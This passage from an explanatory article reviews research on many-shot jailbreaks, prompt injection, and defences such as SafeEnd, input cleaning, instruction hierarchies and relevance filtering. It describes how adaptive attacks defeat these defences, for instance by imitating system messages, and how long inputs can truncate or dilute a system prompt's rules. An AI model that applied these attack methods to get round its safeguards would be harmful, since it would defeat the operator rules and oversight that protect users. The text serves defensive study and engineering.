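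The invented help-desk curve from earlier, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, shows what this means for an attacker. With no floor, the number of exchanges needed to reach a target NLL is

n = (C / target)^(1/α)

For a target of 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Change to the model | Exchanges needed | Tokens, at 250 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 64,000 |
| C doubled to 16 | 1,024 | 256,000 |
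| α halved to 0.25 | 65,536 | 16.4 million |

A window of a million tokens easily holds 1,024 exchanges, but not 65,536. A higher intercept (a larger C) can still help, especially if the exponent α is already small. At α = 0.1, doubling C multiplies the number of exchanges an attack needs by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, unless the attacker lowers C again with another jailbreak.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

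Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that change the prompt but not the model. One, which Wei and colleagues had proposed alongside their in-context attack, places examples of refusals before the incoming text. The other places a warning about jailbreaks before and after it. Against deception prompts with 205 demonstrations, the refusals lowered the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, and the warning lowered it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter prompts.

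The refusals may have been too few to matter. If each example shifts the odds by a similar amount, as in the help-desk calculation, ten refusals cancel only ten harmful exchanges. A warning can change how the model interprets all 205 harmful exchanges at once. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that labelling bad advice as negative examples removed almost all of its effect.

Anthropic has described the successful method in two ways. The paper by Anil and colleagues credits the warning text for the fall from 61% to 2%, while the company's post about the paper attributes the fall to a technique involving "classification and modification of the prompt". Both could be true if a classifier picks out suspicious prompts and the software adds a warning to those, but the paper describes only the warning. The difference matters to a developer because a warning on every prompt might make the model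 too cautious with ordinary customers, whereas a classifier spares most of them but can miss an attack.

The 2% figure also comes from a single category of request. In the main experiment, deception prompts of the same length succeeded 72.7% of the time rather than 61%, so the two tests probably differed in some way. That gap is much too small to explain the fall from 61% to 2%. Anil and colleagues left the warning's effect on ordinary use for later work.

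### One refusal after the question

Chen and colleagues made a single refusal much more effective by moving it to after the user's final question. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds one exchange there, made up of a harmful request and a clear refusal. The exchange is the same for every prompt and every model. The developer doesn't need access to the weights or a way to recognise attacks.

They explain the effect with their account of drift in the model's internal state. They argue that safety training has taught the model to map many different harmful requests onto one compact region that leads to refusal. A single refusal therefore pushes the state strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples push it more weakly in scattered directions.

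These are the success rates of a many-shot attack on HarmBench requests, in per cent, as Chen and colleagues report them for 32 demonstrations:

| Model | No defence | Ten refusals added to the prompt | SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 55.0 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 34.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 9.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The defence's effectiveness depended mostly on where the safety exchange appeared in the prompt. On Llama, the attack succeeded 58.0% of the time when the exchange came at the start, 42.5% when it came in the middle, and 4.2% when it came at the end. This may also explain why refusals placed before the prompt had so little effect in the earlier Anthropic test.

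The drift account doesn't predict this. Chen and colleagues' equation for the shift in the model's state adds up the effects of the examples regardless of their order. They also place the correction at the user's question, but models of this type read from left to right, so text after the question can't change the state the model has already computed there. A simpler explanation is that the reply now begins right after a refusal, which is the most recent evidence of how the assistant behaves. SafeEnd could work for that reason even if the theory behind it is wrong.

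The undefended rates are less certain than they appear in the table. Chen and colleagues' main results give a rate of 39.5% for Qwen at 32 demonstrations, but their separate test of longer prompts gives 22.0% at 32 and 39.5% at 256. Kim and colleagues, who used different demonstrations and a plain instruction, found that Llama 3.1 8B never complied. The size of the improvement therefore depends on which baseline is right. The rates with SafeEnd were more consistent, staying at or below 4.2% on four models as the number of demonstrations rose from 32 to 256.

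SafeEnd also stopped two kinds of attack that escalate over several turns of conversation. Their success rates ranged from 36% to 100% without a defence and fell to 0.0% with SafeEnd in all 16 combinations of attack, model and request collection. These uniform zeros should be checked by hand, because the main judge, a model called LlamaGuard-3, detects unsafe content. It would count a reply as a successful defence even if the reply ignored the user's question and talked about the added refusal.

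The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Across seven tests of general ability and long-document work, no model lost more than 0.7 points. On Llama, the share of harmless questions it wrongly refused rose from 9.0% to 9.2% in one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% in another. The largest change was on Qwen, whose wrongful refusals doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% in one of the tests. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to each reply. By comparison, the fine-tuning method MUSE raised Llama's wrongful refusals from 9.0% to 28.0% on the first test, and the many-shot attack still succeeded 25.0% of the time.

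SafeEnd's refusal wouldn't help the shop whose assistant has started to answer in French, because there is nothing to refuse. The shop could instead try adding a different example after the customer's question, one in which a customer writes in French and the assistant answers in English. None of these studies tested this kind of defence with ordinary instructions.

### Cleaning the input and training on forged conversations

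*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that training can flatten the curve after all. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study. The paper combines fine-tuning with input cleaning. In the conversations that chat models receive, special tokens mark where each message begins and who wrote it. The software that hosts the model can delete these tokens from anything a user submits, so an attacker who wants to forge a dialogue has to invent other labels for the two speakers.

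The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 prompts. The attack prompts contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of harmful answers or insults and ended with a refusal or a polite answer. Half used the real markers, and half used invented labels inside a user message. The researchers also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles so that the model would keep its ability to chat and learn from examples.

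The attacks in the main test had 48 demonstrations, or 28 for one of the four sets of questions. Two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged the replies. These are the percentages that Claude judged inappropriate, out of 100 attacks in each case:

| Final questions | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, same source as training | 44 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful, second source | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
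| Harmful, third source | 21 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless, answered with insults | 96 | 73 | 0 | 1 |

Cleaning alone worked so well on harmful requests that fine-tuning had nothing left to improve. On insults, cleaning still left a failure rate of 73% as judged by Claude and 54% as judged by GPT-4, which fine-tuning nearly eliminated. The insults test is the most similar of the four to the help desk, because the examples change only the manner of a harmless reply. Cleaning alone would probably not be enough to protect the shop's rule.

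Cleaning may also not work on stronger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B was too weak to understand the invented labels. Anil and colleagues found that swapping, translating or replacing the speaker labels did not change the exponent and, if anything, seemed to make the attack more effective.

Fine-tuning also changed the exponent, which it had not done in the Anthropic study. For three of the four sets, the NLL of the bad reply no longer fell with more demonstrations. For harmful requests from the training source, it still fell, but about half as steeply when the attacker used invented labels. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the Anthropic study to their training examples with invented labels. Without those examples, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

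The range of attack lengths may matter as much, because a model can learn to resist 48 demonstrations without becoming resistant to 480. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested with up to 30, so they measured whether the protection carried over to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths that had also appeared in training.

Their own projection suggests that this is a concern. They estimate that the fine-tuned model would start to comply with harmful requests from the training source at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so an attack of the projected length would fit, and someone could test the projection directly.

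The side effects were mostly mild. The fine-tuned model wrongly refused fewer harmless questions than before, and did as well as the original on a task that it could solve only by learning from examples. Its score for general conversation fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, a change within the margin of error. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies. On one set of real user conversations, Claude chose the original reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned one 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery think the fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style, and that more varied training conversations would fix this.

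Of two other ideas, one failed and the other seemed too risky. Adding vectors to the model's internal state, to help it tell its own words from the user's, either had no effect on the attack or disrupted normal use as well. Training the model to predict the bad replies inside the forged conversations flattened the curve very effectively, perhaps because it sharpened the distinction between real and forged replies. Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned this method because the model might also learn to give bad replies itself.

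### Marking who said what

Input cleaning protects the markers that show who wrote each message. Other defences train the model to give those markers more weight. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) proposed ranking the developer's system message above the user's messages, and the user's messages above web pages and other tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this order.

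"The Instruction Hierarchy" distinguishes between lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher ones and those that conflict with them. If the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman and the user asks for Spanish, the model should comply, because the system message doesn't rule it out. For instructions that fit, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" across messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one, or to refuse if the task made that impossible.

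Wallace and colleagues report that their model's resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, although they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data. The model also refused or ignored some harmless requests, but they expected more data to fix this.

The hierarchy ranks the assistant's own earlier messages below the user's, so it covers forged replies. But the training examples that Wallace and colleagues describe involve an explicit instruction or request, such as a request for a link in a web page, and the help desk's eight French exchanges contain none. A developer could use the same method to train the model to answer as if the exchanges were absent, but the model would then also ignore examples that the developer wants it to follow. Anthropic's targeted fine-tuning was a narrower version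 of this idea, and it left the exponent almost unchanged.

Later work has added more ranks and studied how models learn them. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels instead of three, which gives ten pairs that can conflict. The method penalises more serious violations more heavily, and a tool result that overrides a safety rule counts as worse than one that overrides a user's request. The paper defines the problem as conflicting instructions, so it does not cover a series of examples without an instruction.

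*When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that models also learn to rely on role labels without any special training, because their training data contains many saved conversations in which the assistant nearly always obeys the system message. Attackers can therefore target the software that assigns the labels. If they make a tool result look like a system message, the model gives it the same influence, so training a model to respect ranks makes correct labelling more important. Input cleaning also helps prevent this kind of disguise.

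Structured queries apply a similar idea to a single task. StruQ, a 2024 method, puts the developer's instruction and the material it applies to in separate parts of the prompt, and trains the model to follow only the instruction. Meta SecAlign, from 2025, also trains a model to ignore instructions in outside material. In a film-review classifier, either method would treat a command inside a review as part of the review. Neither is designed to handle altered examples that the developer has put in the trusted part by mistake, as could happen when an application retrieves them from a database.

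### Filtering retrieved text by relevance

A filter can also remove hostile text before the model receives it. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) keep only the passages most relevant to the user's question. A planted command usually concerns something else, such as an advertisement in an article on architecture, so the filter should remove it without having to recognise it as an attack.

The filter splits the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters, usually a sentence or two. A separate small model turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. MINE then looks for the set of passages with the highest value of

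−½ log(1 − s²) − λV

Here s is the similarity between the question and the average of the chosen passages, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. V measures how widely the passages spread around that average, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.4, sets the weight of that spread. The first term is 0.22 at s = 0.6 and 0.005 at s = 0.1. Phan and colleagues call the first term mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another, but under their assumptions it is just the similarity on a different scale.

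MINE gives each passage a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 steps, and keeps the passages with the highest weights. It keeps five from a short text and 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. This avoids checking every possible set of passages, which would take too long because 100 passages can form 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

The penalty for spread is important. On short texts with Llama 3.1 70B, attacks succeeded 7.64% of the time when passages were chosen by similarity alone, compared with 0.55% under the full method.

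For the long-context test, the team used another model to expand 694 short question-answering texts to an average of 4,032 words, then inserted commands in five fixed styles. MINE kept the attack success rate at or below 3.31% for every style on all three models. They also built an adaptive attack, for an attacker who knows the filter and its settings, with two passages on the same topic as the text at opposite ends of the document. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on the long texts, in per cent:

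| Defence | Correct answers, fixed attacks | Attack success, fixed attacks | Correct answers, adaptive attack | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 75.5 | 2.9 | 98.9 |
| Question repeated after the text | 69.9 | 25.5 | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Trained detector | 72.1 | 0.0 | 23.2 | 0.0 |
| MINE | 89.3 | 0.4 | 65.1 | 23.2 |

Against the adaptive attack, MINE failed nearly a quarter of the time. Phan and colleagues call it the only defence that remains usable, but this overstates its advantage, since repeating the question gave almost as many correct answers. The trained detector blocked every attack but removed so much text that the model could rarely answer.

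The adaptive attack succeeded against MINE only 4.8% of the time on the short versions of the same texts. A longer document gives the attacker more places to hide malicious text, and MINE keeps eight times as many passages from it as from a short one. Even the long texts are short compared with a many-shot prompt, which can contain tens of thousands of tokens.

Relevance is also the wrong criterion for catching poisoned demonstrations. If a customer asks about a late parcel, an earlier exchange about a late parcel is highly relevant, even if the answer is in French. MINE would probably keep that exchange and might place it first. Phan and colleagues distinguish commands that change the model's task from poisoned passages, which are on topic by design and change the answer. One of their five fixed styles imitates the boundaries between user and assistant messages, but only to introduce a command,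 not to show a pattern of behaviour.

### Attackers who adapt

The tests in this section fall into two groups with little overlap. Safety training, added refusals and warnings, SafeEnd, and cleaning with fine-tuning were tested against harmful or insulting demonstrations. The instruction hierarchy, structured queries and MINE were tested mainly against injected commands, although the hierarchy's tests also included jailbreaks. A good result against one kind of attack is weak evidence of how a defence would perform against the other. The system message that Liu and colleagues used to mark text as untrusted comes closest to being tested against both, because the test combined bad advice with a request to continue the pattern.

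Both groups relied mainly on attacks fixed in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests greatly overstate how well a defence works, because a real attacker can study it and try again. They designed attacks against each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

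Their automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes a new text, sends it to the defended model, scores the result, and uses the score to improve the next proposal. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts so far. In another, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the attacks. The team also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

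The results include several methods related to those described above:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks (%) | Adaptive attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters mark off part of the text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| Prompt sandwiching | The user's request comes again after outside text | As low as 1 | Above 95 |
| StruQ | Training to separate instructions from data | Near zero for most of the 12 defences | 100 |
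| Meta SecAlign | Training to ignore instructions in data | 2 | 96 |

The attacks on StruQ and similar trained defences mostly worked by imitating system messages inside the untrusted text. *When Context Gets Root* describes the same weakness. A model that has learned to obey high-ranking text can be steered by anyone who can imitate that text convincingly.

Separate detectors, which read a prompt and block it if it looks like an attack, did little better. The adaptive attacks got past three of the four more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously hostile, so a stricter detector would also have blocked many harmless prompts. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Any detector has to read everything the model reads, including retrieved examples, tool results and earlier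 conversation.

These results assume a capable attacker. The team allowed large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, gave the attacking program the detector's confidence score, which a commercial service might not reveal. They tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. A shop that wants to keep its help desk answering in English faces less determined attackers than a company protecting private email. But people in the competition succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information about the defence. On a selected subset, they succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

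None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested was designed specifically against poisoned demonstrations, so their study doesn't show that SafeEnd or Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning would fail. It does show that the low attack success rates reported for both are weak evidence of safety. The many-shot attacks on SafeEnd all came from earlier work. Ackerman and Panickssery did let the attacker replace the deleted markers with invented labels, but only in ways that resembled their training data. The written warning that lowered a success rate to 2% is a type of defence that did badly in the adaptive tests. For three defences that change the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defence and without it.

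An adaptive test for these methods would let the attacker choose the number, topic and wording of the demonstrations, add other text around them, and revise the whole prompt after each failure. For SafeEnd, the attacker should also know that an unrelated refusal will follow the final question. Success rates under these conditions could be much higher than 4%. Researchers would also have to read a sample of the successful replies, because an attacker who keeps revising a prompt against an automated judge may find harmless replies that the judge wrongly marks as harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

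## What long inputs do to an instruction

The warning that lowered the success rate of one many-shot attack from 61% to 2%, like the shop's English-only rule, can work only if the model receives it and gives it enough weight. A long input can interfere with either condition, even if it contains no bad examples or hostile commands, as in the case of a washing machine manual.

### Several meanings of "context overflow"

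Developers and researchers use "context overflow" to mean truncation, the loss of an instruction in a summary, or dilution. In dilution, the instruction stays in the prompt word for word but influences the reply less because so much other text surrounds it.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) used the term earlier, in another sense. The paper describes a competition in which more than 2,800 people tried to make language models output a set phrase in spite of their instructions. ChatGPT tended to keep writing after the phrase, which spoiled the attempt, so one team added thousands of tokens to its prompt until the context window had room for a reply of only about five tokens. The paper calls this trick Context Overflow. Another part of the prompt overcame the instructions, and the filler only cut the reply short. The organisers deducted points for long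 prompts but doubled the score for success on ChatGPT, so the filler gained more points than it lost.

### A request that is 300 tokens too long

Suppose the help desk's model has a context window of 8,000 tokens, and the application reserves 1,000 of them for the reply. The shop's system prompt has grown to 300 tokens and still contains the sentence "Answer only in English." A customer sends a French document of 7,000 tokens, with a question at the end. The total is 1,000 + 300 + 7,000 = 8,300 tokens, which is 300 more than the window can hold.

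Dropping the oldest text would again remove exactly the system prompt, but other policies sacrifice something else:

| What the software does | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Drops the oldest tokens | The whole document, but no system prompt |
| Protects the system prompt and drops the next oldest tokens | The system prompt and the last 6,700 tokens of the document |
| Drops tokens from the middle | The system prompt and a document with a gap of 300 tokens |
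| Uses part of the reserve | Everything, with room for a reply of 700 tokens |
| Rejects the request | Nothing |

If the software protects the system prompt, it cuts the first 300 tokens of the document instead, which may be a title page or the safety warnings. If it drops whole messages rather than single tokens, it removes the customer's entire message, because that is the only unprotected one. The model would then receive the shop's rules and no question.

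If the request is over the limit by a smaller amount, part of the system prompt remains. With a document of 6,850 tokens, the request is 150 tokens too long, and dropping the oldest text removes only the first half of the system prompt. The language rule survives if the shop wrote it in the second half. The cut can also fall inside a sentence, so that "Do not promise refunds" loses its first two words and becomes an instruction to promise refunds.

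If nobody reserves room for the reply, it can also push out the system prompt. The system prompt and the document take up 7,300 tokens, leaving 700 in the window for the reply. In the mechanism AWS described in its 2024 post, each token beyond those 700 pushes one token out at the start of the window, so a 1,000-token reply would push out the whole system prompt.

### What current software does when the window is full

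OpenAI and Anthropic reject many overlong requests by default, but OpenAI's "auto" setting removes part of the conversation instead, and its documentation is inconsistent about which part. OpenAI describes the service as dropping items from the beginning of the conversation in its Ruby library reference, but from the middle in a version of its Java reference, *Class Response.Truncation*. On a literal reading, a system prompt sent as the first item would be lost under the Ruby description and kept under the Java one. Neither description mentions an exception for system prompts.

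*Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the "beginning" version, so that is probably the current one. The developer who started the thread also reports that "auto" cut every conversation of more than about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the models' limits. This report is unconfirmed. In another thread, *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, a user concludes that OpenAI's interface for live conversations drops the oldest exchanges but keeps the instructions. The user inferred this from the phrase "post-instruction conversation tokens" in the documentation, not from a statement by OpenAI.

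Anthropic has changed its policy at least twice. According to an older documentation page, *Understanding the context window*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on, the service returns an error instead of silently shortening a request when the prompt and the maximum reply together exceed the window. For Claude 4.5 and newer models, Anthropic accepts such a request. If the reply reaches the end of the window, it stops, and the application receives a code that gives the reason. The help desk's request would go through, since its 7,300 tokens of input fit, and the reply would stop after 700 tokens. The rule would not be cut, but the customer might get an answer that ends mid-sentence. The HackAPrompt team arranged something similar on purpose.

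Applications add their own policies for overlong input. When a request is too long, Claude Code, a programming assistant from Anthropic, first retries with less room reserved for the reply. If no reduction is enough, it compacts the conversation into a summary, which may omit a rule that truncation might otherwise have cut. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has a dedicated error for input that exceeds the context window.

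These defaults make silent truncation less likely than AWS's post implied, at least for developers who call a model directly. But AWS also warned that an application's limit is often smaller than the model's because of how the server or software is configured. A person who runs an open model on a home computer also has such a limit, either one they chose or the tool's default, and needs to find out what the tool does with input that exceeds it.

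AWS recommends checking the input's length in ordinary program code before the model receives anything. The check should include the system prompt, any retrieved text and the expected reply, and count tokens instead of characters, because unusual text can produce many more tokens than ordinary prose of the same length. AWS also advises against revealing the exact limit in error messages, since an attacker could use it to work out the size of the system prompt.

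The AWS post's demonstrations are weaker than its advice. In one, a user enters a very long string of filler and then asks for other users' names, and the model replies with five, starting with John Doe and Jane Smith. AWS presents this as retrieval of sensitive information, but a model could easily invent such names. The post also doesn't compare the result with that of a short prompt or show that any instruction had left the context window.

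### How extra text could dilute a rule

The weights that an attention head gives to the tokens in a prompt add up to one, so any extra text takes some weight away from the rule. Suppose the shop's rules about language take up 50 tokens, and each counts 20 times as much as a token of filler. With N tokens of filler, the rules' share of the attention is

(50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + N)

| Filler tokens | Share of attention on the rules |
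|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

This sum shows why a rule might weaken as a prompt grows, but it is a poor guide to how much, partly because filler doesn't all push the reply in the same direction. If 100,000 tokens of mixed text push in random directions, most of their effects cancel, leaving about 0.99/√100,000, or 0.3%, which is less than the 1% from the rules. But nearly every token in a French manual makes a French reply more likely, so their effects add up.

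An attention head calculates a score for each token and turns it into a weight with the exponential function, so a small increase in score can greatly increase the weight. If a filler token has a score of 0, its weight is 1, and a token with a score of about 3 has a weight of 20. For a 50-token rule to keep half the attention against 100,000 tokens of filler, each rule token would need a weight of 2,000, or a score of about 7.6. Training could produce heads that score instructions this far above filler.

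A real model also has many heads in many layers, and some may ignore the rule while others attend to little else. Early layers can copy information about the rule into later tokens, so the last layers can use it without attending to the start of the prompt. The sum leaves out distance, which matters because models encode each token's position and some of their layers attend only to recent text. The effect of length on a particular rule therefore has to be measured in experiments.

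### Finding one sentence in a long text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covers 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has an interest in showing that short, selected inputs work better than long ones. However, it released its code so that others could repeat the tests.

In the main experiment, the researchers hid one sentence in a collection of essays or scientific papers and asked the model about it. They tested eight input lengths and placed the sentence in 11 positions. Accuracy fell as the irrelevant text grew, and harder questions can't explain the decline because the question stayed the same. Accuracy fell faster when the sentence had less in common with the question. Adding even one similar but wrong sentence also lowered accuracy.

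A standing rule may be harder for a model to use than a hidden sentence. A customer's question about cleaning a filter has almost nothing in common with "Answer only in English" and doesn't ask what the rule is. But developers train models to obey a system prompt, not a stray sentence in an essay. Chroma did not test rules of this kind.

The team also gave the models 306 questions about past chats, with either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens on average) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they more often declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not contain the dates of two events, although it did.

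In another test, which comes closer to measuring how well models follow instructions, models had to copy a text of up to 10,000 words in which the same word repeats except in one place. All the models became less accurate as the text grew, and some began to produce words that were not in it. But the required reply grew along with the input, so the test doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from reading a long text and how much from writing one.

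All 18 models found the hidden sentence more reliably when the sentences around it were in random order than when they formed coherent essays, so the number of tokens alone does not explain the models' performance. Chroma does not claim to know why the order mattered.

Newer models may do better. Anthropic claims leading results for Claude on two tests of long inputs, MRCR and GraphWalks. These tests don't establish how well Claude follows a rule, because the model has to retrieve a particular earlier request in MRCR and search a network of connected points in GraphWalks.

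### Whether prohibitions fade

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether twelve models followed formatting rules during a scripted investigation of a software fault. On the second turn, each model read a policy file with eight rules. Three required something in every reply, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary against all eight rules.

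The study includes 4,416 trials, usually 30 for each combination of model, conversation length and added text. Results for individual rules exist for only four models. These are the percentages of summaries that followed each rule after 5 turns and after 25, with no text added:

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
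| Begin with a status label | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
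| No use of "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

Gamage concludes, mostly from results for Mistral Large 3, that models follow prohibitions less often as a conversation gets longer but keep following requirements. Mistral's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% after five turns to 33% after 16 and 20% after 25, while every summary included the required incident number. If this pattern is general, a company that monitors its assistant by checking for required phrases could fail to notice that the assistant no longer follows a prohibition.

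The full results support a narrower conclusion. Most of the prohibitions held, and Qwen 3.5 usually left out the required audit tag. Gamage didn't measure how often the models would have broken each rule if they hadn't been given it. A model is likely to use bullet points in a long technical summary but may rarely write "however" in one, so the prohibitions that lasted may have been the ones that were easy to follow.

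The models may also have been imitating their own earlier replies. Each reply that contains the incident number or uses bullet points is an example for the next one, so the prompt could fill up with examples that the model wrote itself, some of which contradict the rules. Gamage acknowledges this possibility but considers dilution the main cause, partly because Nemotron and Mistral sometimes left out required elements early in the conversation. Yet Nemotron included the incident number more often as the conversation went on, which is what accumulating examples would produce. Replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that follow all the rules would help separate the two explanations, but Gamage left that for later work.

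Another part of the experiment added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. After five turns, the definitions lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. After 25 turns, Mistral's compliance was 20% with or without them.

For two other models, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with somewhat longer neutral definitions. This neutral text accounted for only 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so the content of the added text apparently mattered more than its length in these models. Across the whole study, failures increased with the number of tokens, and the number of turns made no measurable difference after controlling for tokens. But dilution by length alone would not explain why neutral text had so little effect in these two models. Gamage had no access to the models'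 attention weights, so dilution remains a hypothesis.

The results may also be weak evidence about system prompts. Gamage discusses the danger to operators' rules, but the rules tested came from a file that the model read during the conversation. Training that ranks system messages above tool results could make the same rules last longer in a system prompt. The study included no security rules, such as a ban on revealing passwords.

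Some models followed their instructions almost as well in long conversations as in short ones. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, and Gamage could not establish why. Kimi K2.5 broke at least one rule in at most 20% of trials at any conversation length, and GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even after five turns, so its failure rate could not rise in longer conversations.

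*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with changing instructions, helps to separate the effect of a rule's age from that of the conversation's length. When the testers added or replaced rules at random points, accuracy fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. But when they replaced the rules every ten turns, accuracy jumped each time, even at turn 41. A long conversation therefore doesn't stop a model from following a new rule. Accuracy also dropped when new rules joined old ones, so some of the decline comes from the number of rules rather than the amount of text.

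### Trained refusals in long prompts

A long input might make refusals less reliable, even though it can't cut off safety training. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a collection of harmful and harmless tasks for agents with simulated tools. Before or after each task, they added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, which was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the task, or descriptions of other tasks. They used only the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, so that failures would be more likely to come from length than from difficulty.

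With random tokens after the task, the four models changed as follows between no padding and the longest padding:

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Success on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 million | About 5% → 40% | 80% → 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | About 80% → 10% or 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped, then rose near the limit | Fell by 10 points |
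| GPT-5 | 400,000 | High throughout | Not tested beyond 10,000 tokens |

The two figures for Grok differ because the paper contradicts itself. According to the abstract, the refusal rate fell to about 10%, but according to the main text it halved, which would put it at about 40%.

With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't make it more useful to an attacker. It may have refused less often because the padding diluted the harmful requests until the model no longer detected them. GPT-4.1 nano refused more often and completed fewer tasks, both harmful and harmless. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of its new refusals.

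The agent sometimes refused only after using a tool, and long inputs made these late refusals a larger share of all refusals, especially for Grok. A late refusal can leave part of a harmful task done. The exact rates are less certain, because GPT-4.1 nano judged the refusals of three of the four models, including its own, and the companies that provided access to the models may have applied their own filters.

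GPT-4.1 nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and descriptions of other tasks. Descriptions of other tasks add competing instructions, so the model has to work out which task to do as well as read more text.

### Where to put an instruction

Earlier research, known as "lost in the middle", found that models were worse at using facts from the middle of a long input. Chroma found no notable effect of position when the 18 models it tested had to find a single sentence. But in the copying test, models placed the odd word more accurately when it came near the beginning, especially in long texts. Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding after the task did more damage than padding before it, for both GPT-4.1 nano and Grok. They suggest that models have trouble connecting an instruction with a reply that starts many thousands of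 tokens later. The best position may therefore depend on whether the model has to find a fact, copy a text or carry out a task.

For the help desk, the simplest precaution is to keep the English-only rule in the system prompt and repeat it after the customer's document. The repetition adds only a few tokens, and the jumps in accuracy on *SEQUOR* suggest that having stated a rule recently helps. Gamage similarly recommends repeating prohibitions at least every ten turns for Mistral Large 3 and every seven for Qwen 3.5, and asserts that this restores compliance, but reports no experiment that tests it. The interval for Qwen also seems to come from conversations without the extra tools. With them, Qwen followed the ban on bullet points only 10% of the time after five turns, so a reminder after seven would come too late.

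If the help desk still answers in French, the shop needs to know whether the rule was cut off or diluted. It can compare the number of tokens it sent with the number the provider reports the model received. It could also add a rule that requires a certain word in every reply and see when the word disappears. It should run this test in a fresh conversation with one long document, because in an ongoing conversation the model might keep copying the word from its earlier replies after the rule has gone.

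## The inbox that was too long

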